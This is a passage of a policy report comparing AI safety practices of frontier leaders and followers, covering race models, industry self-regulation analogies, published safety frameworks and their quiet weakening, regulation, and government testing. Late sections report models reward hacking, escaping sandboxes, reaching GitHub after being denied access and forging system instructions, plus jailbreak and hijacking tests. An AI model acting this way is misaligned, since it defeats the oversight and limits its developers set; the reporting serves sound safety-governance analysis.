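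Advocates of a race to the top would object to the term −s in the score. If customers pay more for a safe model, some precautions help a developer win. The disagreement is partly about which precautions have this effect. A model that doesn't insult customers is easier to sell, but few buyers will ask whether the developer removed virology papers from its training data.

### Races in which developers can respond

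In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need a number of rounds to reach the prize. Taking precautions lowers a developer's payoff each round and slows its progress, and the balance between safe and unsafe behavior depends on how far away the prize is. Only the developer that skips precautions bears the risk, so the model leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes open-weight models worrying.

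*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a very large disaster won't make every developer cautious if they all share the loss. Suppose that deploying an untested system brings a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000, and that being first is worth 1. A developer that is sure its rival will deploy faces an expected loss of 10 whether it deploys or waits, but if it waits, it also gives up the benefit of being first. A disaster ten times worse would raise the expected loss to 100 in both cases, so the developer would still do better by deploying.

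That reasoning assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the developer's own. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If holding back makes a rival somewhat more likely to hold back too, the size of the disaster matters again. In the same example, a developer that lowers the chance of deployment by only 10 percentage points avoids an expected loss of 1, which equals the value of the prize.

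Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study when this works. In their model, two firms each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue until the percentage growth in profits from further development falls below the rate of disaster. For example, it continues if its profits would grow by 10% a year and the annual risk of disaster is 4%.

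If both firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past the point where both should stop under this rule. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may keep going until the disaster happens, because neither can count on a quick response. A firm also has less reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may never stop.

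Faster news can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to go first. Still, Fudenberg and Koh's result makes the finding about ignorance less general than it sounds. Knowing a rival's capability can lead a developer to cut corners, but a developer that knows its rival has stopped may be able to stop too. A public ranking shows only capability. Verified reports of what each developer tests and what it does with the results would come closer to showing whether it has stopped.

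In this model, risk depends only on the frontier, so a trailing firm adds none of its own. That assumption is reasonable for the risk of a machine escaping control, but it leaves out the risk that a follower gives everyone a dangerous capability that a leader had restricted.

### Pressure from outside the race

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a classic of organisational sociology, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main cause. They described three processes, all of which could operate among AI developers.

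Coercive pressure comes from organisations that a company depends on, such as governments, investors or large customers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Copying a respected organisation is easy to defend when nobody knows the right way to do something, and nobody yet knows how to prove that an AI model is safe. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and standards. Safety researchers who move from a leader to a follower may bring their view of what counts as an adequate safety test.

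The last two resemble the race to the top, but they don't depend on profit. A company could copy a leader's framework, including its mistakes, because its managers don't know what else to do.

Access to a large market is a more specific form of coercive pressure. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described how trade can raise standards in a region towards those of its dominant economy, such as Germany in Europe. He named this the California effect, after the state that plays the same role in America. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) similarly argues that the European Union's rules spread abroad without any treaty because companies want to sell in the EU.

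Bradford explained the conditions in an interview with Revue Européenne du Droit. The market has to be large and fairly uniform, so that exporters can't ignore it, and the government has to build institutions that can regulate. It also has to want strict rules and aim them at consumers, who can't move abroad as easily as capital. Finally, making one version of the product for everyone has to be cheaper than making several.

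This last condition would affect AI safeguards unevenly. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could filter requests from Europe more strictly than requests from elsewhere. Training a separate model for Europe would be much harder, so a European rule about training data would probably change the product worldwide. An open-weight release is the same file in every country, but a developer that gives it away and earns almost nothing in Europe would lose little by ignoring European rules.

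### How an environmental standard spread

ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how companies manage their effect on the environment, offers a quantitative test. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in October 1996. Like an AI safety framework, it covers procedures rather than results. A factory has to set up a management system and commit to improvement, but it doesn't have to show that it pollutes less.

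The standard spread quickly but unevenly. *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2004) reports 22,897 certificates worldwide in 2000. Japan had 5,556 certified facilities at the end of 2001 and Britain had 2,534, while the United States, with a much larger economy than either, had only 1,042. Differences between countries also grew, with the standard deviation of their certificate counts rising from 2.57 times the mean in 1997 to 2.91 times in 2000.

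Potoski and Prakash compared 59 countries to find out why. For each factor, the table gives the difference in certified facilities between a country one standard deviation below average and a country one standard deviation above, with the other factors at their averages.

| Factor | Difference in certified facilities |
|---|---|
| Strictness of the country's environmental rules | +142 |
| Flexible enforcement of those rules | +73 |
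| Citizens' membership of international organisations | +71 |
| Adoption of the standard by export markets | +29 |
| Number of environmental law firms | −43 |

Trade does spread the standard, as Vogel's argument predicts. Car makers such as Ford and General Motors also spread it by telling their suppliers to get certified. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) covered 108 countries over seven years and again found that trade encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had adopted the standard. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2021) reviewed 20 years of such research and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that a real effect remained after correcting for this.

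The difference in adoption associated with strict domestic rules was about five times as large as the difference associated with trade. The comparison covers a single point in time and relies on managers' reports of how strict the rules were, so it can't prove that the rules caused adoption. A causal link is plausible, though, because a factory that already has to meet strict limits needs most of the same management system anyway, so getting the certificate costs it less.

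The negative effect of law firms could matter for AI. An audit may uncover violations, and in a country where people sue often, a company may prefer not to know about them. An AI developer that tests for dangerous capabilities likewise creates a record of what it knew before release. The threat of lawsuits could discourage testing unless the law protects companies that look for problems or punishes those that don't.

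Countries whose companies had strong product brands had fewer certificates, and Potoski and Prakash suggest that the certificate substitutes for a well-known name. A little-known AI follower that wants to sell to foreign banks might therefore gain more from a published framework than a famous leader would. But the gain may be small. *The Impact of ISO 14001 Environmental Standards on Exports* (2021) found that certification in Ecuador raised a firm's chance of becoming an exporter by 0.31 percentage points, a relative increase of about 4%.

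### Policies that stay on paper

A certificate is useful only if it changes what a company does. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, which organisations protect by keeping the structures separate from their daily work. A company can then have a safety policy, a safety committee and an annual safety report without changing how its engineers work.

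The American chemical industry came close to this. Its public reputation collapsed in the 1980s after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme with over 100 management practices that every member had to accept. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check them. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

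King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. Companies could use membership to hide carelessness, because outsiders found it harder to tell careful members from careless ones when all had signed the same code. Between 1988 and 2001, plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants fell by about 4% a year over the same period.

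ISO 14001 had better results than Responsible Care. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining improved compliance with government rules. The difference may be due to third-party audits, which the International Organization for Standardization strongly encourages and Responsible Care did not require. Potoski and Prakash's later paper, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), found that whether the standard reduces pollution depends on how strict a country's own laws are.

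In American nuclear power, a government regulator backs the industry's own safety inspections. The industry's association inspects plants, and it twice passed its findings to the government. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies could not easily have punished one another this way, because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can agree on. AI developers would face the same problem if they tried to enforce a common safety standard without government backing.

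### Why a missing practice can go unnoticed

Catch-up growth depends on somebody noticing a gap and wanting to close it. If a model can't write working code, a benchmark shows it in an afternoon and customers go elsewhere, but a gap in safety may produce no such signal for years.

Suppose that a developer with weak safeguards has a 2% chance of a visible disaster each year, and that good safeguards would reduce it to 0.5%. The developer has a 90% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, compared with 98% if its safeguards were good. Five years without a disaster are therefore very little evidence that a developer's safeguards are good, even though weak ones make a disaster four times as likely each year. Managers at a developer with weak safeguards might sincerely conclude that better ones are unnecessary.

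Some missing safety practices are easier for outsiders to notice than others. Anyone can ask an open-weight model for dangerous instructions and see whether it refuses, or check whether a company has published a safety framework and read it. It is much harder to find out whether the company protects unreleased weights from its own staff, how hard it looked for dangerous capabilities, or whether it ever delayed a model because of what it found.

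Even careful testing may not establish how risky a model is. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, and by the time a long laboratory trial ends, stronger models have come out. A follower can cite this uncertainty to justify skipping an expensive safeguard, and a leader that wants its rivals to adopt the safeguard has trouble proving that it is needed.

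### What each view predicts

The three views predict different things for the practices that outsiders can observe.

| Practice | If competition spreads safety | If competition erodes safety | If outside pressure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Followers publish them within months of the leaders and make them stricter over time | Followers publish none, or publish vague ones and weaken them when a rival gets close | Followers publish them around the time that a law or a large customer demands it |
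| Testing | Followers test for the same dangers as leaders and report the results | Followers skip the slowest tests, and skip more of them as the race tightens | Followers run the tests that somebody outside checks, and few others |
| Released models | Safeguards catch up with the leaders' after a lag, as capability does | Followers' safeguards are weaker than those on a leader's model of equal capability | Safeguards depend on where and to whom the developer sells |

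Published frameworks are the weakest evidence for choosing between these views, because a developer under any of these influences might write one. Tests and safeguards are better evidence of what a company is willing to give up for safety, because they cost more.

The timing of followers' safety frameworks would also help show why they adopt them. Competition or imitation is the likelier cause if followers publish soon after the leaders do, before any law requires it, while outside pressure is likelier if they wait for the law. Another test is to compare companies that are equally far behind the frontier but face different rules. If outside pressure matters most, Mistral, which is based in the European Union, should have different safety practices from a Chinese or American follower of similar capability. If competition matters most, their practices should be much the same.

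The most informative event would be a follower finding a dangerous capability in its best model, holding the model back when no law required it to, and losing customers to a rival as a result. Neither the race model nor the theory of outside pressure could easily explain that decision.

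## Which safety policies followers have published or signed

Only two of the nine followers listed earlier, Meta and Amazon, have published a safety framework. Frameworks should be among the first signs that followers are converging with leaders in safety practice, because they are easy to copy. The research non-profit METR (2025) has even released a free template with sample text and blanks to fill in.

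### How frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, over half of them that year.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these documents, and the dates in the table come from that archive. The last column gives the date each company signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework. Sixteen companies made the commitments at a summit in May 2024, and four more joined later.

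| Developer | First public framework | Months after Anthropic | Signed Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (leader) | 19 Sept 2023 | – | May 2024 |
| OpenAI (leader) | 18 Dec 2023 | 3 | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind (leader) | 17 May 2024 | 8 | May 2024 |
| Naver (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 | 9 | May 2024 |
| Magic (US) | 2 July 2024 | 9 | Feb 2025 |
| Meta (US) | 3 Feb 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
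| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 Feb 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft (US) | 8 Feb 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| Amazon (US) | 9 Feb 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (US) | 10 Feb 2025 (draft) | 17 | May 2024 |
| Cohere (Canada) | 11 Feb 2025 | 17 | May 2024 |
| Nvidia (US) | 17 Feb 2025 | 17 | Feb 2025 |
| Mistral (France) | none | – | May 2024 |
| Z.ai (China) | none | – | May 2024 |
| MiniMax (China) | none | – | Feb 2025 |
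| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | none | – | no |
| Thinking Machines (US) | none | – | no |

"None" means that no public framework had appeared by September 2026, when Zhu still counted the same 12 publishers. A company could have published one since then or have one it keeps private.

A developer's distance from the frontier is a poor predictor of whether it has a safety framework. Naver and Cohere have one, although neither is among the closest followers. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model but does not have one. Z.ai's models have been about six months behind the leaders' in general capability, but Z.ai had still not published a framework three years after Anthropic published its first.

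### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories promised to explain how they would assess their models' risks and in what circumstances they might not release a model. They had until 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris. Of the 16 companies named in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), nine had a framework by that date, counting the draft that xAI published that day. Cohere published its framework a day late. MLex (2025) reported three days before the deadline that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed. Magic already had a framework and Nvidia published one ten days later, but the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, did not publish one.

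Twelve of the 20 signatories have now published a framework. That count excludes IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six, Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, have not published one. In a press release on EIN Presswire (2025), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that most of the original signatories had failed to keep at least part of the promise. It named Mistral, and also Meta and xAI, even though those two had published frameworks.

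Seven of the 12 frameworks appeared within 15 days in February 2025, and a deadline set by governments fell in the middle of that period. Competition doesn't explain the timing well, because there is no sign that customers began asking for frameworks then. The deadline carried no penalty, and it worked far better on American companies than on others. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere.

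### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the 12 documents for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how developers identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and govern the whole process. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

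| Developer | METR's elements, out of 9 | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% |

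The scores are low partly because the standard is high, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. They measure only what a company has promised in its framework. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Publishing late does not by itself explain low scores. The seven companies that first published in February 2025 scored 17% on average, while Naver and Magic, which published in mid-2024, averaged about 11%. The three leaders averaged 29%, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI scored high. Google scored slightly below Meta. Revision may matter more than the first publication date, since all three leaders had revised their frameworks by the time of the study and Naver and Magic had not.

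Leaders and followers share several gaps. No company scored above 10% for a process to find kinds of risk it had not already thought of, and none reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Followers may have copied these omissions from the leaders, or they may have left these things out because nobody yet knows how to do them well.

Governance is a better test because good provisions are already public. A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 75% on governance, but the median score is 20%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk is zero, and seven of the 12 score zero on internal audit. Followers could have copied Anthropic's text on these points with almost no effort. Most of them copied the outline of a framework but left out the provisions that would give someone inside the company the power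 to object.

METR found that all 12 frameworks have sections on safeguards, accountability and future updates, but only nine have capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere set no such conditions. Unlike the leaders, Cohere also leaves out the risk that a model acts autonomously or replicates itself, arguing that research on the subject is immature. It concentrates instead on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

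### Changes that companies did not announce

A follower can publish a framework and then quietly loosen it. Zhu measured how often this happens by tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions at seven companies. Zhu compared each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and judged whether any change was material, for example because it altered the threshold for action, the strength of the obligation or what followed from a bad test result. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

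Companies published such an account for eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and companies failed to identify 252 of them (64%). They mentioned 134 of the 252 only in general terms, for instance by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, and didn't mention the other 118 at all. They failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

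Zhu didn't compare leaders with followers, but the counts for each company make this possible.

| | Three leaders | Meta, Microsoft and Naver | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material changes, including new commitments | 266 | 126 | 88 |
| Clearly announced | 39% | 29% | none |
| Announced only in general terms | 37% | 29% | none |
| Not mentioned | 24% | 42% | all |
| Weakenings, as a share of changes to existing commitments | 83% | 60% | 65% |

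The other companies were less open about their revisions than the leaders, and xAI never explained one. The difference is probably larger than the table suggests, because the table leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. But the leaders weakened more commitments. Anthropic accounts for 103 of their 156 weakened commitments, mostly in two large revisions. A follower that copied the leaders' latest frameworks in 2026 would therefore have copied looser documents than the earlier versions.

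These results are less certain than the exact counts imply. Zhu was the only human coder, and language models did the independent checks. Their codes largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but less so on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only in general terms. The sample has seven companies, so one unusual revision can move the averages considerably.

In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the frontier. The edit deleted "match or", so the framework then covered only models that exceed it. A company trying to catch up mostly builds models that match the frontier at best, so the edit could have put most of Meta's models outside its own policy. Meta's next version, in April 2026, added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu traced.

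xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. In June 2026 xAI also dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a standard test, replacing it with a general statement about acceptable risk.

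### How well companies kept an earlier promise

Frameworks are too recent for a full record of whether companies obey them, but companies have had longer to keep an older set of promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had done what it promised.

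The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Meta and Amazon scored 67% each and Apple scored 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%. Companies that make no such material received credit automatically, which raised the average, but the eight that do make it still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may protect their weights well but disclose little, since describing a security system can help an attacker.

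The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The extra two months can't explain much of this difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. If so, widening a voluntary agreement brings in companies that are less likely to keep it.

Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government. Competition seems to be enough to make companies keep the promises that help them sell a product, but it does much less to make them keep their other promises.

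### European and American law

Two governments have turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty for some developers. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice or in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

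Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They also have to report serious incidents and send their framework to the EU's AI Office. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that had signed by the end of 2025. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer is on the list.

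Mistral has not published a framework, but its signature means it may well have written one for the AI Office. The public still can't look up what Mistral would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, though its regulator may be able to.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

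At least two companies prepared for California's deadline. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI issued a new version of its framework on 30 December, whose title uses the law's term "frontier artificial intelligence". The law requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but this hasn't made revisions easier to follow. In Zhu's sample, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. The law lets them explain why they revised a framework without listing what they changed, and Zhu proposes that it require such a list.

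Fines for breaking one's own framework could also encourage developers to write vaguer ones. xAI's replacement of a number with a general statement about risk is consistent with this, but the overall share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% before the law to 72% after it. There were only a few revisions in either period, so the law may have made no difference.

Both laws apply only to developers above a certain size. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53, as passed, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires only companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. DeepSeek's R1, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, would fall below both compute thresholds. Followers that need less compute to reach a given capability may avoid rules that applied to the leader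 when it reached that capability. Fewer followers will be exempt as they train larger models.

### Chinese rules on content and on catastrophic risk

China has binding AI rules, but they mainly restrict the content models produce. Since 2023 it has required generative AI services for the public to keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the political system. A developer can put a lot of work into meeting these rules without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, so compliance isn't evidence that it has adopted the leaders' safety practices. A Chinese company without a safety framework may still have safety staff.

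China has relied on voluntary measures to address catastrophic risk. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes a set of industry safety commitments that resemble those made in Seoul. The two sets of commitments have so far not led to similar documents. DeepSeek, one of the companies that made the Chinese commitments, had still not published a framework of its own by September 2026.

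Chinese developers have a local safety framework to copy. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a risk-management framework for frontier models. Neither is a leading commercial follower, so the document is closer to METR's template than to a commitment by DeepSeek or Alibaba.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it neither tested frontier models itself nor placed binding requirements on Chinese developers. Some of its member organisations do test models for outputs ranging from content that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality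 of these tests is sometimes unclear.

China may adopt binding rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. It isn't yet clear whether those standards will address catastrophic risk or mostly extend the rules on content. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how the country sees its technological and economic position. Strict requirements may therefore depend partly on whether China's leaders think their companies are strong enough to meet them.

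### The White House accord

The newest American agreement is voluntary too. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump on controls for advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it mainly covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and make an independent committee of its board responsible for the results.

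These are largely the governance provisions that Stelling and colleagues found missing from most frameworks. If the signatories carry them out, Meta and xAI could move closer to the leaders in the area where copying had been weakest. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose a lenient auditor. On 3 December the White House said the six had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

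All six signatories already had a framework, so the accord did not add any follower that lacked one. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Thinking Machines did not sign either, so American companies near the frontier do not always take part.

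### Which pressure explains the pattern

Followers' written safety policies are only partly converging with those of the leaders. Meta, Amazon and xAI now have frameworks that are similar in outline to Anthropic's but have weaker governance. Most open-weight followers have no public framework.

The idea that competition spreads good practice explains the beginning of this history best. OpenAI and Google published frameworks before any law or deadline required them to, though both were leaders, and Google did so only days before the Seoul summit. Followers then published in a rush around a date set by a government, and most changes to existing commitments since then have weakened them. If competition had kept spreading good practice, followers would have joined steadily and frameworks would have become stricter. The weakened commitments fit the view that competition erodes safety, but erosion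 alone can't explain why so many companies wrote a framework in the first place.

Government pressure fits the timing better and helps explain what kind of document each company produced. Each company has done roughly what the authorities closest to it asked for, and seldom much more. xAI revised its framework just before a California law required it to publish one. Mistral signed a European code under which it sends its framework to a regulator. DeepSeek, which joined Chinese commitments and must follow Chinese content rules, has published no framework.

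Company size doesn't fully explain which developers have safety frameworks. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft can easily spare the staff to write one, but Magic and Cohere have frameworks despite being small, and Alibaba, a much larger company, has none. Imitation probably explains why the frameworks have similar outlines, but not why Z.ai, which has successfully imitated the leaders' models, has no framework.

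China's planned legislation could be a clearer test. If it requires public frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish one within weeks of the deadline, then they hadn't done so earlier mainly because nobody with power over them had asked them to.

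## What followers test and which safeguards they ship

Test results and released models are better evidence of a developer's conduct than its published framework, because a developer may test carefully without publishing one or ignore a good one. The broadest count of published results covers nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, checked the 857 models these developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 for safety results tied to a particular model. It found some for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine releases had results available by launch day.

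### Published results

The 3.6% figure probably makes these developers look worse than they are. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, reports that SemiAnalysis didn't count a main model's results toward its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship and then released it in ten sizes would get credit for one release out of ten. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and it warned that a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. DeepSeek, for example, describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models in a general document about its training. It may well have run them, but without results for a named model, outsiders can't judge how hard the tests were or how the model did.

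SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding depends less on how one counts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, covers all three. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the internet and the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who used only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. By September 2026 the Chinese followers were therefore more than 15 months behind in this practice, about twice the longest recent estimates of their lag in capability.

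In 2025 Amazon published an evaluation of its Nova Premier model that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and concluded that the model was safe to release under Amazon's own safety framework. Nova Premier may have passed easily because it was some way behind the frontier. Still, DeepSeek and Moonshot have neither published a framework nor matched Amazon's tests. This one comparison can't establish that writing a framework led to the testing.

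Chinese developers have been more open about models misbehaving during training. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, searched technical papers from 2026 for reports of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek was the frankest. It reported that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, but didn't mention the model's tendency to look for answers outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which developers run it. MiniMax discussed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but didn't mention sandboxes.

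In a September paper, Alibaba's researchers compared their own model with competitors' and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried as well. The researchers didn't measure how often the attempts succeeded. These results are evidence about loss of control, but the companies also have a commercial reason to collect them, because a model that cheats on programming tasks is a bad product. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model knows too much about viruses, since that needn't hurt sales.

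Governments can also reduce what a developer publishes. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, saying that all of them were already known. It later removed the list, and its website now says that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville notes that American federal law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either. The public first heard about one OpenAI incident from the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

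### What outside testers found

Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2's cyber skills, safeguards or resistance to hijacking when CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the model in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

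The testers also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the tasks weren't framed as openly malicious. It had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. Z.ai's refusal training seems to work when users admit to bad intentions, so an attacker could avoid refusals by not mentioning them. But refusing may not have been right, because security researchers ask for the same work to learn how serious a flaw is.

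GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer would have counted against the model.

GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads. The testers tried 31 public attacks and used the most effective one for each task, and none succeeded. When a program kept improving the attacks, the model resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as American closed ones. Companies that let agents read their email care about hijacking, so these results fit the idea that competition spreads only the precautions customers want.

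A year earlier, DeepSeek's models were far easier to misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, criticised both their security and their performance. After a common jailbreak, the best-protected DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The two evaluations tested different developers' models on different requests, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but GLM-5.2 at least shows that an open-weight follower can train a model to refuse much more reliably than DeepSeek's did.

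British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together while it was available only as a service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The table combines its results with AISI's observations of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last column refers to the 32-step simulated attack on a company network described earlier.

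| Model | Response to attack tasks | ExploitBench score | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Never refused in CAISI's test | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop it | 32% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Occasional refusals, which testers overcame by trying again | – | – |
| Best American models | Not comparable, because testers had the outside filters switched off | – | 28.5 |

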